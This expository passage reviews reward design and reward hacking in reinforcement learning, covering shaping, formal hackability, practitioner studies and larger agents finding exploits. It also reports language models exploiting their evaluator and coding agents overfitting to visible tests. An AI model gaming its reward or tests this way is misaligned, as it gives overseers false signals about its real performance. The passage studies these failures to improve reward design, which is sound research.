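Driving researchers still use many shaping terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bonuses for reaching waypoints and for each step without a collision, among others. *CaRL* (2025) instead bases its reward mainly on the share of the route completed, and infractions either end the episode or reduce that share by some factor. With large training batches, PPO failed to optimize a popular sum of shaped rewards but did well with this simpler one. The simpler reward still needs the ordering test, because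 neither kind of penalty can by itself make a crash score lower than staying parked when the car keeps some or all of the credit for its progress.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the test into a score. A person ranks pairs of behaviors, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the returns agree:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

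P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1.

In their driving example, success earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on 10% of trips averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. If a person ranks that car below the parked one but agrees with the reward on the other five pairs, the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so a harmless disagreement would give the same score. The designer still has to look at which pairs the person and the reward rank differently.

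Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between rewards for a small grid task. When the practitioners could see the score, their success rate at picking rewards that produced good policies rose by 41%.

### When no pair of policies can go wrong

An ordering test covers only the pairs that someone thought to compare. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a reward is safe for every possible pair. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π' such that

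J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed plan, the true reward and the designer's reward are an unhackable pair, because leaving out one room can make two plans tie but can't reverse their ranking.

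The true reward and the designer's reward become a hackable pair if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 2 under the true reward but only 1 under the designer's. Always cleaning the bedroom, and cleaning the attic one time in ten, is worth 1.1 under both, so the designer's reward is higher for the worse policy. Whenever two policies earn the same designer's reward but one is truly worse, a small chance of an extra rewarded action is enough to make the worse one score higher.

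Among all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The same condition applies when comparing only nearly optimal policies or only policies that rarely act at random.

With a finite set of policies, another unhackable reward usually exists. The original theorem required only that two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which measure how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, a second reward can only agree with the first, reverse its ranking or produce a tie.

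Potential-based shaping preserves the full ranking of policies because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that any shaping reward that preserves the best policies for every task reward also preserves the full ranking.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem that only two other changes preserve the ranking of policies in a known environment: multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Apart from these cases, adding a shaping reward makes the combined reward and the task reward hackable, unless all policies are equally good under the combined reward.

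This can happen even if the best policy stays the same. A bonus of 0.01 for each step to the right in the corridor is too small to make looping the best policy. But compare these two agents:

| | Task return | Combined return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks into the wall for 100 steps, then goes straight to the goal | 0.302 | 0.369 |
| Loops next to the goal forever | 0 | 0.585 |

When a slow agent switches to looping, its combined return rises while its task return falls to zero. A learner could get stuck looping, even though going straight to the goal would earn more.

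Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking only among policies with the same distribution of starting states. With the corridor potential that rises from −1 to 0, a direct walk from the start has a task return of 0.826 and a combined return of 1.826. A single step from the last cell has a higher task return, 1, but a lower combined return, 1.05. An ordering test on a shaped reward should therefore start both behaviors in the same state.

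Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It doesn't distinguish bad policies that training would easily reach from those it would never reach, so a reward can count as hackable without leading to reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving.

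### Rewards designed by trial and error

Designers commonly train an agent, look at the result, adjust the reward and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

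The task was Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 for not being hungry, but 97% of participants added shaping.

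In 53% of cases, the final reward had the wrong best policy for at least one placement of the food and water. Most rewards worked when the two were close together, and failed only when they were far apart. One participant gave these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at most steps, even though each value looks reasonable. The food can be nine steps away, and thirst returns after ten steps on average, so the agent might eat only briefly before walking back for a reward of −1 per step. Comparing the return from endless drinking with the return from alternating between food and water would have revealed the mistake.

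The usual cause was that participants rated how good each state was (83% did this) without considering how the rewards would add up, which only 30% mentioned.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had fitted their rewards to a particular algorithm. They retrained agents with each participant's rewards using three standard algorithms, and counted a reward as overfitted if one of the participant's other attempts did clearly better with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted. The threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, at about four more steps without hunger per episode, but some differences were large. One participant's discarded reward gave about 28 such steps per episode with DDQN, a variant of DQN, while the final choice gave almost none.

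A larger experiment tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning. Their ranking at γ = 0.99 was almost uncorrelated with their ranking at γ = 0.8 (rank correlation 0.07). With one reward, the agent avoided hunger for about 47 steps per episode at γ = 0.8 but only six at γ = 0.99. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a training setting. The designer can then retune the training reward for each algorithm without changing the measure of success.

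### Stronger agents and new exploits

A reward can pass every check with one agent and still fail with a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood sugar control, and in an Atari game. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging the agents' neural networks, and in some tests by training longer, allowing finer actions or providing better observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. The true reward dropped as capability increased for five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of those cases the drop came with a sudden change in behavior.

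In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, which can produce a higher reward. For example, if 19 cars travel at 20 meters per second while one waits on the ramp, the average speed is 19. If the waiting car merges and all 20 slow to 18, the average falls to 18. A designer who tested only the small networks would have missed this problem.

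Greater capability didn't always cause harm. In the Atari game, one reward encouraged agents to survive while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also raised their scores.

Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so checking their correlation is not a reliable safeguard. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they reported was close to chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

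Recent work on language models partly supports these findings. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a model-size threshold in one environment. Models visibly exploited their evaluator only once they also showed measurable signs of reasoning about what it would accept.

*SpecBench* (2026) finds the opposite trend among coding agents. Strong and weak models alike scored almost perfectly on the tests they could optimize for. All scored lower on held-out tests of the same software, but the drop was much larger for weaker models. One likely reason is that these agents also received a written specification, which stronger models can understand better, while the agents of Pan and colleagues had only the reward.

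### Penalizing known exploits

Once a check reveals an exploit, the designer can add a penalty for it. Osei tried this with the cleaning robot that had learned to cover dirt instead of delivering it to the bin. A second robot received the same sensor reward and potential-based shaping, plus a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered and for still holding dirt when the episode ended. Excluding shaping, covering a patch then earned 1 − 2 = −1, while delivering one earned 1.

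| Final test | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Patches delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

A designer could tell the robots apart by their number of deliveries, but not by their sensor scores. The study's text describes the penalized robot's policy as free of abandoned dirt, but by the study's own count, that robot still ended the episode with one undelivered patch.

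The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of cleaning as intended. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its deliveries fell back toward the level of the unpenalized robot. Osei used a single layout and reported one final test per robot.

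The study also proves an exact relation for this environment:

total gain in sensor score = deliveries + number of penalized events

This holds because the robot can raise the sensor score only by covering a patch or picking one up, and it either delivers each patch it picks up or is still holding it at the end. If the designer allowed at most K penalized events per episode, deliveries could fall short of the sensor gain by at most K. Osei did not train a robot with such a limit.

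The same relation shows how much the designer has to know. With a penalty of 2, the total reward apart from shaping equals deliveries minus penalized events. A designer who can count the penalized events can work out the number of deliveries from the sensor score, and could have rewarded deliveries directly. If the task had an exploit the designer hadn't thought of, the penalty wouldn't cover it and the guarantee would no longer hold.
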